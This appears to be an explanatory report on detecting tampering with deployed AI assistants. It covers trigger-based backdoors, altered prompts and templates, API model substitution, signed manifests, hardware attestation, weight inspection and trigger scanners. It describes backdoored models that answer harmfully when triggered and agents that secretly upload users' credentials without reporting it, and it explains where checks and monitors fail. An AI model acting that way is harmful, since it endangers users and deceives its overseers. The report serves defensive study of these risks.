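Changes that resemble ordinary mistakes can take far more questions to detect. Su and colleagues show that (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) answers are enough to keep the test's error rate below δ. For ε = 0.001 and an error rate of 5%, that is about 7.4 million answers. The tester also has to know which kind of answer to count.

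The value of ε depends on the questions. A backdoored model may have an ε of zero on ordinary questions and close to one on questions that contain the trigger. A tester who could guess the trigger would need only a few questions, but if one possible question in a million contains it, a tester choosing at random would need a million attempts on average to find one.

### A prompt change that ordinary tests missed

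Su and colleagues tested this by adding a harmful instruction to a system prompt. The instruction applied only when the user's message contained a trigger. On tasks without the trigger, Qwen2.5-7B made the same decision as the clean system every time. On 58 tasks with the trigger, 81.0% of its answers were harmful, compared with 48.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for Qwen2.5-14B. Three models are too few to show that more capable models are easier to exploit this way.

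The matching decisions don't quite prove that ε was zero, although Su and colleagues treat them as proof. Two systems can make the same decision in different words, and the model read the extra instruction whether or not the trigger appeared. A test comparing the exact wording, or the probabilities behind each word, might have found a difference. The altered chat templates described earlier are a clearer example of zero ε, since without the trigger they give the model the same input as the genuine template.

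Comparing the prompt's hash with the one in a manifest revealed the altered prompt without asking the model any questions. In the main study, the manifest check also detected all six kinds of tampering, but this was guaranteed because each one changed a part that the manifest listed. When Su and colleagues moved the harmful instruction into the chat template, which the manifest didn't list, the system passed both the hash check and the ordinary tests, yet 86.2% of its answers were harmful when the trigger was present. Adding the template's hash to the manifest would allow the check to detect this change, provided the attacker can't alter the manifest too.

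### Identifying a model from its answers

A tester can also use the answers, right or wrong, to identify the model that wrote them. This is called fingerprinting. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes a well-known method, LLMmap, which sends eight prepared questions to an application and passes the answers to a classifier trained on the replies of known models.

Su and colleagues built a similar system that uses 40 questions. It picked the right model from three candidates 76.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. One difficulty was that two of the models gave identical answers to 37.5% of the questions, even though one had more than four times as many parameters as the other.

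They point out that this kind of fingerprint covers only one of their six parts, because changes to the other five leave the model in place. Not all fingerprints have this limit. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that identifies the inference engine and the hardware from a model's replies, but the tester must already know the model and the system prompt.

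Fingerprinting is also poorly suited to detecting tampering because its designers often want a fingerprint to recognize a model despite small modifications. A good fingerprint should therefore still identify a copy with seven edited neurons as the original. Fingerprinting can expose a provider that sells one model under another's name, but a match could lead a firm to trust a copy that contains a backdoor.

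### Checking whether an API serves the stated model

Many customers use a model through an API, which connects their software to the provider's machines. They see only the replies, so the provider could quietly substitute a cheaper model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the Llama services they audited deviated from the reference weights. A deviation can have an innocent cause, such as different rounding.

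Unofficial resellers are a greater worry. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that claim to offer access to official models and found that 187 academic papers had used them. In an audit of three of them, some fingerprints suggested that customers were not getting the model they had paid for.

A provider that substitutes only some replies is harder to catch. It might also recognize an audit's requests and send them to the genuine model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends test questions that look like ordinary traffic.

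Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for partial substitution. The auditor needs a copy of the stated model's weights and proceeds in four steps:

- Collect one reply to each of, say, 200 ordinary questions.
- Calculate how surprising each reply is under the stated model, in standard deviations above what is typical for that model.
- Adjust for the provider's temperature setting, which makes all the replies more or less surprising together.
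- Count the replies that remain more than three standard deviations above typical, and raise an alarm if there are too many.

Honest providers choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default prompts, so a test that compares them all with one reference can raise false alarms. The threshold therefore comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

Mei and colleagues tested the method on two open models. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the method raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

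The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. When the developer's own platform served it and the replies were long, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of the requests. The same release was much easier to catch when another provider served it. A model with a precise edit would resemble the original even more closely than an earlier release does, so this test is unlikely to detect it.

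The method may be better at detecting some altered prompts. One service openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Those flags are false alarms for someone checking only which model is running, but a firm worried about hidden instructions would want to know about the extra text. A flag doesn't show whether that text is harmful. The test also requires a copy of the model's weights, so customers of closed models can't use it.

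### Watching an API for changes

A customer who can't get the weights can still compare an API's current replies with its past ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent a single letter and recorded the probabilities the API reported for the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages. On small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

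The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The main obstacle is that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway, report these probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this problem by searching for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature, the reply switches between the two, and even a tiny change to the model can make the same one appear every time. If the model hasn't changed, three new replies to one such prompt would all agree a quarter of the time by chance. With five prompts, the chance of this happening on all of them is only about 0.1%.

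A 23-day trial on 53 services detected eight lasting changes. A provider's public log confirmed one of them, in which the company redirected customers from one Mistral model to another. The cause of most of the others remains unknown, because the method detects a difference without showing whether it came from the weights, the prompt or the hardware.

Both methods were tested on fine-tuning, random noise and the removal of weights, but not on backdoors. An edit to neurons that are almost inactive on ordinary text might barely affect the reply to a one-letter prompt. Both methods also must start with an untampered model, because a firm that begins monitoring after the tampering will record the tampered model as normal.

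### How long Anthropic's faults went unrecognised

Accidental faults give some idea of how well output tests work in a large commercial system. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records a bug that worsened some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and a second that affected Sonnet 4 and another model from 26 August to 5 September. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the faults affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic did not open a public incident until early September, about four weeks after the first bug began.

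In a later report, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*, the company explained that its evaluations had missed the problem users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Willison (2025) also quotes a notice about a shorter fault, a faulty software update that affected Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours before Anthropic reversed it.

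The monitoring methods above might not have helped much. In their trial, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues counted a change only if the replies shifted by more than 0.5 in total variation distance for at least four days. A fault that affects 16% of requests can shift the replies by at most 0.16.

Something similar happened in spring 2026, this time in Claude Code and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes:

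- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, a deliberate decision that it reversed on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt to make answers shorter, and removed it four days later because it harmed coding.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 16 April 2026) described users exchanging benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed. Anthropic says users' reports helped it find the causes in both years.

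The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the code that had introduced it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The stronger model did better here, but it was reading the changed code, whereas the judges in DIB-Bench saw only answers.

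Nobody was trying to hide these faults, and Anthropic had full access to its own systems. An outsider looking for deliberate tampering would have neither advantage. However, the faults were intermittent and made answers worse in ordinary ways, so they were harder to recognize than some attacks would be.

### Changes that output tests do catch

Testing a model's answers works best for detecting changes that are broad and frequent. Almost any test conversation would have exposed the malicious chat template that put a strange command at the top of every reply. A standard coding benchmark would have revealed the backdoor that removed most of one model's coding ability.

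Smaller changes take larger and more varied tests to detect. Anthropic had tested its new prompt line for several weeks without seeing any harm. After the complaints, it removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If a model normally gets half the questions right, a firm would need to ask each version about 2,200 questions before a drop of three percentage points exceeded twice the standard error.

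The firm in the example could start by recording the answers the clean assistant gives on the machines its programmers will use. Its questions should cover what an attacker would want to change, such as password handling, library choice and code security. Repeating the questions after every update would catch an assistant that had started recommending one supplier's insecure library across many projects, but not one that recommended it only for a customer whose name never appears in the tests.

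## What do hashes, signatures and hardware attestation prove?

Grading a model's answers detects a change only if the test questions reveal it. The firm can instead check the assistant's parts, if it has recorded what each part should be.

### A check on the firm's assistant

Suppose the firm's engineers have finished tuning the assistant and want every server to run exactly that version. They could proceed as follows:

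1. The engineers compute a hash of every part, including the weights, tokenizer, chat template, system prompt, settings and software packages.
2. They list the hashes in a manifest, along with the assistant's name and version number, and sign the manifest with a secret key.
3. Before a server starts the assistant, its loader (the program that reads the files into memory) verifies the signature with a public key that the firm installed there earlier.
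4. The loader recomputes the hash of every file and compares it with the manifest.
5. If a file is missing, changed or not on the list, the loader stops.

The loader verifies the signature first because an intruder could have rewritten an unsigned list of hashes. The engineers should keep the signing key away from the storage that holds the files, so that an intruder who gets into that storage can't sign a rewritten list.

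The table shows what this check, provenance (a record of how a file was built) and hardware attestation each prove.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is identical to the one somebody hashed | Any tampering before that |
| Valid signature | Someone with the key approved the manifest | A corrupt model that the signer approved, or a stolen key |
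| Provenance record | Which system built the file, and from which listed inputs | A compromised build system, or inputs missing from the record |
| Attestation | Which measured software or model a machine loaded | Changes in memory afterwards |

*Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains why engineers who record hashes also need signatures. A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since they recorded the hash, but the file may already have been bad. An attacker who swaps the file before anyone downloads it can't produce the developer's signature. However, Google (2025), which helped to develop model signing, promises users a trustworthy model only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

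An attacker who controls the storage could also reuse a genuine signature. They could supply an older signed version of the assistant, perhaps one with a flaw that the engineers have since fixed, or a different model that the same team signed. The loader should therefore check the model's name and version as well as the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes a similar signature check for KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on groups of servers, but leaves open how the loader should learn which version is the latest.

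The loader must also stop if the signature is missing, since an attacker who controls the storage can delete it. Kliukovkin's design includes a warning-only mode for firms that are still introducing signatures, but this mode gives no protection because the model starts anyway.

### The BadEngram experiment

In September 2026, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, who also ran the chat-template experiments, tested a signed manifest against a new kind of backdoor. Their paper, *BADENGRAM*, describes an attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. The model has a built-in memory, a large table in which it looks up short runs of tokens from its input. A small set of other weights determines how much of each entry enters the model's calculation, and in what form. The attack changed only these weights, which fill six tensors (arrays of numbers) and make up 0.019% of the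 model.

The researchers trained a separate altered copy of the model for each of two benchmarks of dangerous requests. With the trigger, the copies gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the requests in one benchmark and 64.0% in the other. Without it, the rates were 0.9% and zero. One copy also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original model. Chance could easily explain that difference, so a firm that tested the altered model with ordinary questions would have had little reason to suspect it.

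The verifier accepted the genuine checkpoint and rejected the altered one, flagging exactly the six tensors that the attack had changed. Fogel and colleagues describe a manifest that lists a hash for each file, but a file's hash can't show which part changed, so the verifier must also have compared the tensors one by one.

The experiment shows that the scheme works on a full-size model, but not how hard the backdoor was to find, since any change to a listed file alters its hash. Verifying only the main network or only the memory table would have missed the attack, because it altered neither.

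This could matter more as companies adopt models with built-in memories. Some designs let a company store the memory separately from the main network, on cheaper hardware. Fogel and colleagues expect companies to update those files often and therefore guard them less strictly. They recommend a manifest that ties each memory file to the network it belongs with.

Fogel and colleagues list three situations in which their verifier would not help:

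- The model was already malicious when its publisher signed it.
- An intruder has compromised the signing or build system. In October 2026, for example, LiteLLM's own release system signed a malicious version.
- Someone alters the model after the check, for instance by overwriting its weights in a GPU's memory.

The last of these doesn't always require an attack on memory. In KServe, the downloaded files stay on a disk that several programs may share, and one of those programs could change them after the check. If the model server restarts alone, it reads the files again without a new check. Kliukovkin's design reduces this risk by giving the server read-only access, but that can't stop other programs from writing to the disk.

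### Unlisted parts and harmless edits

A manifest protects only the parts it lists. When Su and colleagues moved a harmful instruction into a template that their manifest didn't cover, the hash check passed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that developers often sign the weights or the container image but keep editing the templates and settings afterwards, which leaves the same gap. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would have blocked that paper's attack completely.

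The handling of unlisted files can also be easy to get wrong. in-toto, a widely used format for signed build records, lets a firm write rules about which files may appear at each step. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) notes that under the in-toto specification, these rules allow any file they don't mention unless the list ends with a rule that forbids everything else. A firm could therefore list every file it knows about and still let an intruder add one.

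Some parts are hard to list. The documents the assistant looks up may change every day, and if the firm uses another company's gateway, it can't hash the software that runs there.

A harmless change to a file alters its hash just as a hostile one does. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, rebuilt several published GGUF files from their sources. On a computer with an Arm processor, two of the rebuilt files differed from the published ones only in how they stored blocks of zeros, so the hashes would not match even though the numbers were equal. The conversion software can also write a file path from the user's computer into the output, so two people who perform the same honest conversion may get different hashes.

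An alarm therefore shows only that a part isn't the approved version, and somebody has to find out why. The firm can keep false alarms rare by signing a new manifest every time it approves a change. If engineers often edit a prompt or update a package without signing a new manifest, they will learn to ignore the alarm.

### Provenance records

A provenance record describes some of what happened before a file was signed. The best-known framework for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record identifies the system that built the file and lists the build instructions, the settings and the hashes of the components used.

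*Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains what a build record adds to a registry's signature. Some package registries sign whatever people upload, which protects users from a tampered copy on another site. But if a thief uploads a malicious release with a stolen token, the registry signs it just as it would a genuine one. A build record names the source code and the automated process behind a release, so a user can reject one that didn't come from the project's normal process. This doesn't help if the thief has taken over that process. The record may also be incomplete, because SLSA doesn't require the list of components to be complete or verified (*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*).

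People who run quantized models often have no such record. The developer may have signed the full-precision weights, but that signature doesn't cover someone else's quantized copy. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded the software environment in enough detail to meet their standard for an independent rebuild. Nineteen named the version of the conversion software, but none gave the compiler, the type of processor and the rounding settings.

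A signature from the person who made the conversion would prove only who made it. To show that the file comes from the developer's weights, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same hash. Liu and Tsai tried this with eight files from four repositories that disclosed an unusual amount of detail. They reproduced one file exactly using only the published descriptions. They reproduced seven on an x86 processor after supplying two missing details: the precision used for each tensor and a compiler setting that affects rounding.

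Exact rebuilding is often possible, and the missing details are short enough to publish. With the right compiler setting, the two types of computer Liu and Tsai tested produced identical files in their main comparison. The setting worsened one model's prediction score by 0.06%, which chance could explain. Some conversions also use calibration data, which shows how much each weight matters. When Liu and Tsai recalculated this data for one model from the same text, they got slightly different numbers, and 141 of the rebuilt file's 335 tensors changed. Publishers therefore need to supply the original calibration file and its hash.

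Reproducible builds are far more advanced for ordinary software than for AI models. Volunteers can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and get identical files. But rebuilding a quantized model successfully only proves that the full-precision weights were converted as claimed. If an attacker prepared those weights so that the model misbehaves once they are rounded, a correct conversion will reproduce the attack.

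Training records are harder to verify. *OPEN-1B* (2026) points out that even developers who publish their data and training recipe usually can't prove they followed the recipe exactly. The paper presents a model that its developers describe as the first open-source language model with a fully auditable training run. For almost every other model, the training record is a signed claim that outsiders can't fully check.

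### What attestation adds

The loader's check proves little if an intruder has replaced the loader with a program that always reports success. Hardware attestation is designed to detect this. As a machine starts, it hashes the software it loads. A second computer then sends it a fresh random number, and the machine's processor signs the hashes and the number together, using a key that the chip's maker can vouch for. The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old signed statement. The second computer then compares the hashes with the approved values.

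In the firm's case, the statement would show that the server started with the approved loader. If that loader hashes the assistant's files and adds the result to the statement, the firm also has evidence of which model the server loaded. A statement that covers only the processor's software or the GPU's firmware doesn't prove anything about the weights.

Attestation often comes with confidential computing, in which a chip isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. Nvidia has offered this on its data-centre GPUs since the H100. The isolation makes it harder for other software on the server, including the cloud company's own, to tamper with the program. But the program can still change its own memory, so a malicious package inside it could alter the model after an accurate attestation.

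KServe has already added support for models that stay encrypted until they reach a protected environment. The encryption controls who can read the weights, whereas Kliukovkin's proposal would check whether they are the approved ones. A firm that used only the encryption could still load a corrupted model.

Confidential computing is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, TEE.fail showed that an attacker who attaches a device to a server's memory can extract keys used for attestation, and can use such keys to undermine the protection of Nvidia GPUs too. For a firm that rents servers, attestation is therefore better evidence against tampering by a remote intruder than by a dishonest data centre owner.

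### Who signs and checks models in 2026

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for model signatures in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed manifest that can cover weights, settings, tokenizers and datasets together. The signature is a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models. Contributors came from Google, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and several other companies.

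Nvidia was the first major adopter of model signing. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Nvidia signs each model just before publication, so the signature can't reveal earlier tampering inside the company. The catalogue includes a signed version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Nvidia's signature proves that Nvidia published that copy, but a customer needs evidence from Meta to check whether it matches Meta's release.

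Google tested a more automatic system on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model during upload with the uploader's account identity and records the event in a public log. This would show users which account a model came from, but it wouldn't have stopped PoisonGPT, since a look-alike account can sign its own uploads. The log could help investigators find everything a stolen account had signed.

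Prototypes like this use Sigstore, a service that issues certificates to people and programs after they log in. The certificates normally expire quickly, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen login. The security company Chainguard found a flaw that removed this limit. Its *No, not RSA-2048* explains that a single stolen login token could have let an attacker sign permanently. A firm that relies on signatures therefore also has to keep the verification software up to date.

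Hugging Face, the largest hub, relies more on scanning. Its *Malware Scanning* page states that the site scans every file each time a repository changes. If a file has no result, its scan may be pending or may have failed. In October 2025, the malware-analysis service VirusTotal (2025) announced that it was connecting its own analysis to the hub.

Hugging Face also lets publishers sign their changes. Its *Pickle Scanning* documentation says a signature guarantees a file's origin, not its safety. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing and didn't publish its users' public keys, which made it hard to verify signatures without relying on the site's own "verified" label. An intruder who controlled the site could presumably have faked that label.

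Hugging Face's *Changelog* announced on 8 June 2026 that automated build systems could publish models without storing a secret key. This removes the need for the kind of long-lived token that thieves have used to poison software packages, but someone who takes over the build system can still publish through it.

**Checks at the point of use.** Publishers have made more progress than the firms that run models. Kliukovkin reports that KServe users who download models from ordinary storage still have to arrange signature checks themselves. His proposal to build these checks into KServe was under review in July 2026. Red Hat ships a tool that can verify signed models on a server, but an administrator has to specify where it looks. KServe can also now deliver models as container images, so the signature checks that many companies already apply to software can cover models too.

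The firm writes its own system prompt, so no publisher can sign it, and the firm needs its own manifest and approval process. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt in May 2025, but someone bypassed it. If Grok's servers had accepted only prompts signed by a reviewer, that person would also have needed the reviewer's key.

### What laws and safety frameworks require

The main AI laws cover integrity in general terms and leave the methods to companies. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised modification. This provision doesn't cover the copies of open models that other people download and convert.

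The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. For uses it classifies as high-risk, the Act also calls for measures against poisoned data and poisoned models. None of these provisions specifically requires a signed manifest or hardware attestation, though a company might use either to comply.

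AI laboratories' safety frameworks have concentrated on theft. Anthropic, for example, introduced its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 mainly to make its model weights harder to steal. Strict limits on access also make weights harder to alter, but a company can meet a standard for preventing theft without checking that its servers run the approved model.

Voluntary guidance is more specific. The Coalition for Secure AI approved *Signing ML Artifacts* in September 2025. Banerjee and Aarne want the US standards agency, NIST, to write voluntary frameworks with concrete instructions for protecting AI systems throughout development and use. They also recommend that intelligence agencies test companies' defences by attacking them. These tests would show whether a company's checks work during an attack, which a written policy can't show.

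### Whether the checks are worth the cost

Hashing a model can add almost no time to its delivery if it is done during the download. In Kliukovkin's test with 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters, this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Hashing the data afterwards meant reading it all from disk again, which lengthened delivery from 37 minutes to 57. These figures come from a single server with a fairly slow disk, so hashing might be more noticeable on faster equipment. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to verify signatures, but that time shouldn't grow much with the size of the model.

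The larger burden falls on staff, who have to protect the keys, approve each change and investigate alarms. A strict check also gives an attacker a new way to cause an outage, because corrupting one file can stop every new server from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this risk, which is the right choice for a coding assistant. Programmers can work without the assistant for a few hours, but finding the vulnerable code it wrote over several months would be much harder.

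The benefit is also easy to underestimate, because a signature has no visible effect until somebody tampers with a file. It can then catch an edit to seven neurons as easily as a replaced checkpoint. The firm in the example should at least record the hash of every file when it approves the assistant, and check the files against those hashes each time the assistant starts. Signing the manifest becomes worthwhile once several people or systems can write to the storage. Attestation takes more work to set up, and makes most sense where the firm doesn't control the servers or where a corrupted assistant could do serious damage.

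## Can inspecting the weights or replaying the computation reveal tampering?

A signature won't reveal tampering if the signer approved a corrupted model, and attestation may fail if an intruder controls the machine. The firm can still inspect the weights for signs of tampering. It can also replay some of a server's requests on a trusted machine and check whether the replies match.

### Comparing a model with a clean original

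If the firm has a trustworthy copy of the original model, it can subtract the original weights from the suspect ones. A hash would show that the files differ, but subtraction also shows where the weights changed and by how much. A Lazarus edit, for example, would appear as six or seven heavily altered neurons in one layer.

Fine-tuning makes the comparison harder to interpret because it changes nearly every weight. A few heavily altered neurons should still stand out, but a backdoor that the publisher planted through training would not, because training also spreads its changes across many weights.

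*Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means that somebody has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Most come from individuals, and some have millions of downloads. Their weights all differ from the originals, so a difference doesn't tell a user whether the publisher also added a backdoor.

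A hub could train a better comparison model by fine-tuning the original on clean data with the publisher's method. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues found in *SilentCall* (2026) that this kind of audit could detect their backdoored agents. They think model hubs could afford it but ordinary users could not. The audit also depends on knowing how the publisher trained the model, which a dishonest publisher may not describe accurately.

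Quantization changes most of the weights too, but usually by small amounts. If the converter rounds each weight to the nearest permitted value, no weight within the permitted range should move by more than half the gap between adjacent values. Some converters deliberately move weights further to compensate for errors elsewhere, so a larger change isn't proof of tampering. Repeating the conversion, as Liu and Tsai did, is a more reliable check.

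### Finding an edit without the original

Zeng and colleagues built a detector for Lazarus edits that needs only the suspect checkpoint. It looks for neurons with the unusual weights that such an edit requires. Each neuron in the edited layer has two sets of weights that control when it activates and a third that controls what it adds to the model's output. In an edited neuron, the first two sets tend to point in similar directions, and the third tends to be large and to favour one token.

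The detector measures these three features and two others that the researchers derived from AI models' inspections of edited checkpoints. The two additional features show whether any neuron's weights are unusually large or small compared with the rest of the layer. A simple statistical model combines all five into a probability that somebody edited the checkpoint.

The researchers had 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. They trained the detector on 151 of these and tested it on the other 66. They also asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to inspect all 217 directly, with up to two hours for each. The last column of the table applies the measured error rates to a hypothetical hub where one checkpoint in 10,000 is edited.

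| Inspector | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Clean ones flagged for each edited one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with five features | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) | about 1,060 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 1 of 103 (1.0%) | about 130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) | about 350 |

Astra flagged very few clean checkpoints and gave no decision on the other 102, so a user learns little when it doesn't flag a model. Opus cleared 96 clean checkpoints but also cleared 47 edited ones.

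The detector's false-positive rate was measured on only 31 clean checkpoints, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2% to 26%. The detection rate may also be lower on other models or edits, since all the edited checkpoints came from three base models and one family of edits. An attacker who edited a different layer, or planted a backdoor through training, might leave none of the signs the detector checks for.

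### Why most of a hub's alarms would be false

If one checkpoint in a batch of 10,000 had been edited, the detector would flag about 970 of the 9,999 clean ones and miss the edited one about 9% of the time. This gives the table's figure of about 1,060 false alarms for each edited checkpoint found, so about 99.9% of alarms would be false.

The same detector is much more useful to someone who already has grounds for suspicion. If one checkpoint in ten were edited, about half of the alarms would be correct. A firm might have grounds for suspicion if it had downloaded a model from an account that had published other malicious files.

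A hub could reduce false alarms by giving Astra only the checkpoints that the detector flags. If the two tools' errors were independent, there would be about 14 false alarms for each edited checkpoint found, but the hub would find only about two-thirds of the edited checkpoints. The number of false alarms could be higher in practice, because both tools might wrongly flag the same unusual but unedited model.

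The security company CrowdStrike has also developed a two-stage method for checking adapters made with LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune a model with less computing power. Its *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published in November 2026, presents the method as a check to run before deployment.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes another method for checking adapters, which examines the weights without running the model. An adapter's changes can be separated into independent directions, each with its own strength. Linking a trigger to a response is a simple task, so a backdoored adapter tends to have most of its strength in a few directions. The method is meant for hubs, where running the model to test thousands of adapters would be too slow. However, a harmless adapter that teaches one very simple task might show a similar pattern.

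### Searching a model for its trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the finding that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in three steps:

1. It prompts the model with markers from its chat template, which can make the model repeat fragments of its training data.
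2. It picks out short pieces of the repeated text that might be triggers.
3. It puts each candidate into a prompt and looks for signs of a backdoor, then ranks the candidates.

One sign of a backdoor is that the model's attention mechanism processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Another is that the model's next words become much more predictable, because the trigger forces a particular response. The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger, since part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

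Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with planted backdoors, and reports a low false-positive rate. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, such as a fixed sentence, and less well when the results vary more. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a set of six models that wrote insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger from most.

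A trigger that isn't a fixed string may be even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a specific request, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, but it suggests that the model may repeat too little useful text for the later steps to work.

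The scanner may also miss a Lazarus edit, which requires no training on poisoned text and so may leave no memorized examples for the model to repeat. The detector for Lazarus edits may miss backdoors trained in with poisoned text, because it looks for specially altered neurons rather than memorized examples. A hub would need to run both tests to find both kinds of backdoor.

### Catching an agent's hidden action

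Pallakonda and colleagues tested detection methods on agents that steal credentials. They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on conversations about software tasks. When the system date reached a chosen year, the agents did the requested work but also uploaded the user's credentials. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main tests they never mentioned the upload in their replies.

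The researchers' most practical defence checks each command before the agent runs it, rather than inspecting the weights. A small classifier screens every command, and a language model reads the conversation to judge whether the most dangerous-looking commands fit the user's request. On 10,007 commands, this caught every credential upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. At that rate, an agent that issued 1,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 17 false alarms a day. The check took about half a second per command on average.

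The perfect detection rate covers only one attack, because every malicious command was the same upload. The classifier detected that upload without having seen it in training, but the test doesn't show how well the monitor would recognize a subtler action, such as adding a small vulnerability to a program.

Testers can also look for the harmful action without knowing the trigger by running the model at a high temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common. At a temperature of 1.2, one 4-billion-parameter agent uploaded credentials on 1.28% of ordinary requests. At that rate, 300 requests would have a 98% chance of exposing the upload. A version with additional reinforcement learning uploaded credentials on 0.66% of requests, which reduces the chance to 86%. Testers also need a way to recognize the harmful command.

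An attacker can't easily avoid such leaks by adding more poisoned data. The backdoor never worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but it often activated without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. In those cases, 20 of 27 backdoored models uploaded credentials on more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of 36 when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones.

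Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its answers, can't yet establish that a model has no backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a backdoor's trigger from knowledge of the harmful action it causes. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features of a model's internal activity identified prompts containing a trigger almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the behaviour that followed.

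Detecting when a backdoor becomes active may be easier than finding its trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used internal activity to predict almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. However, when Harabor and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models by shifting their internal activity in a direction based on such a classifier, they did no better than with random directions.

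### Replaying requests on a trusted machine

Even if the approved weights are sound, a compromised server can run different weights or alter the replies. The firm can check for this by sending a sample of requests and replies to a separate machine that holds the approved model.

The comparison has to allow for chance, because a model normally chooses each token partly at random. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a machine with the same seed can reproduce them. In one common method, the server gives each possible token *i* the score

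*lᵢ* / *T* + *gᵢ*

and chooses the token with the highest score. Here *lᵢ* is the model's own score for the token, *T* is the temperature, and *gᵢ* is a random number determined by the seed. The trusted machine calculates the same scores and checks whether the server returned the winning token.

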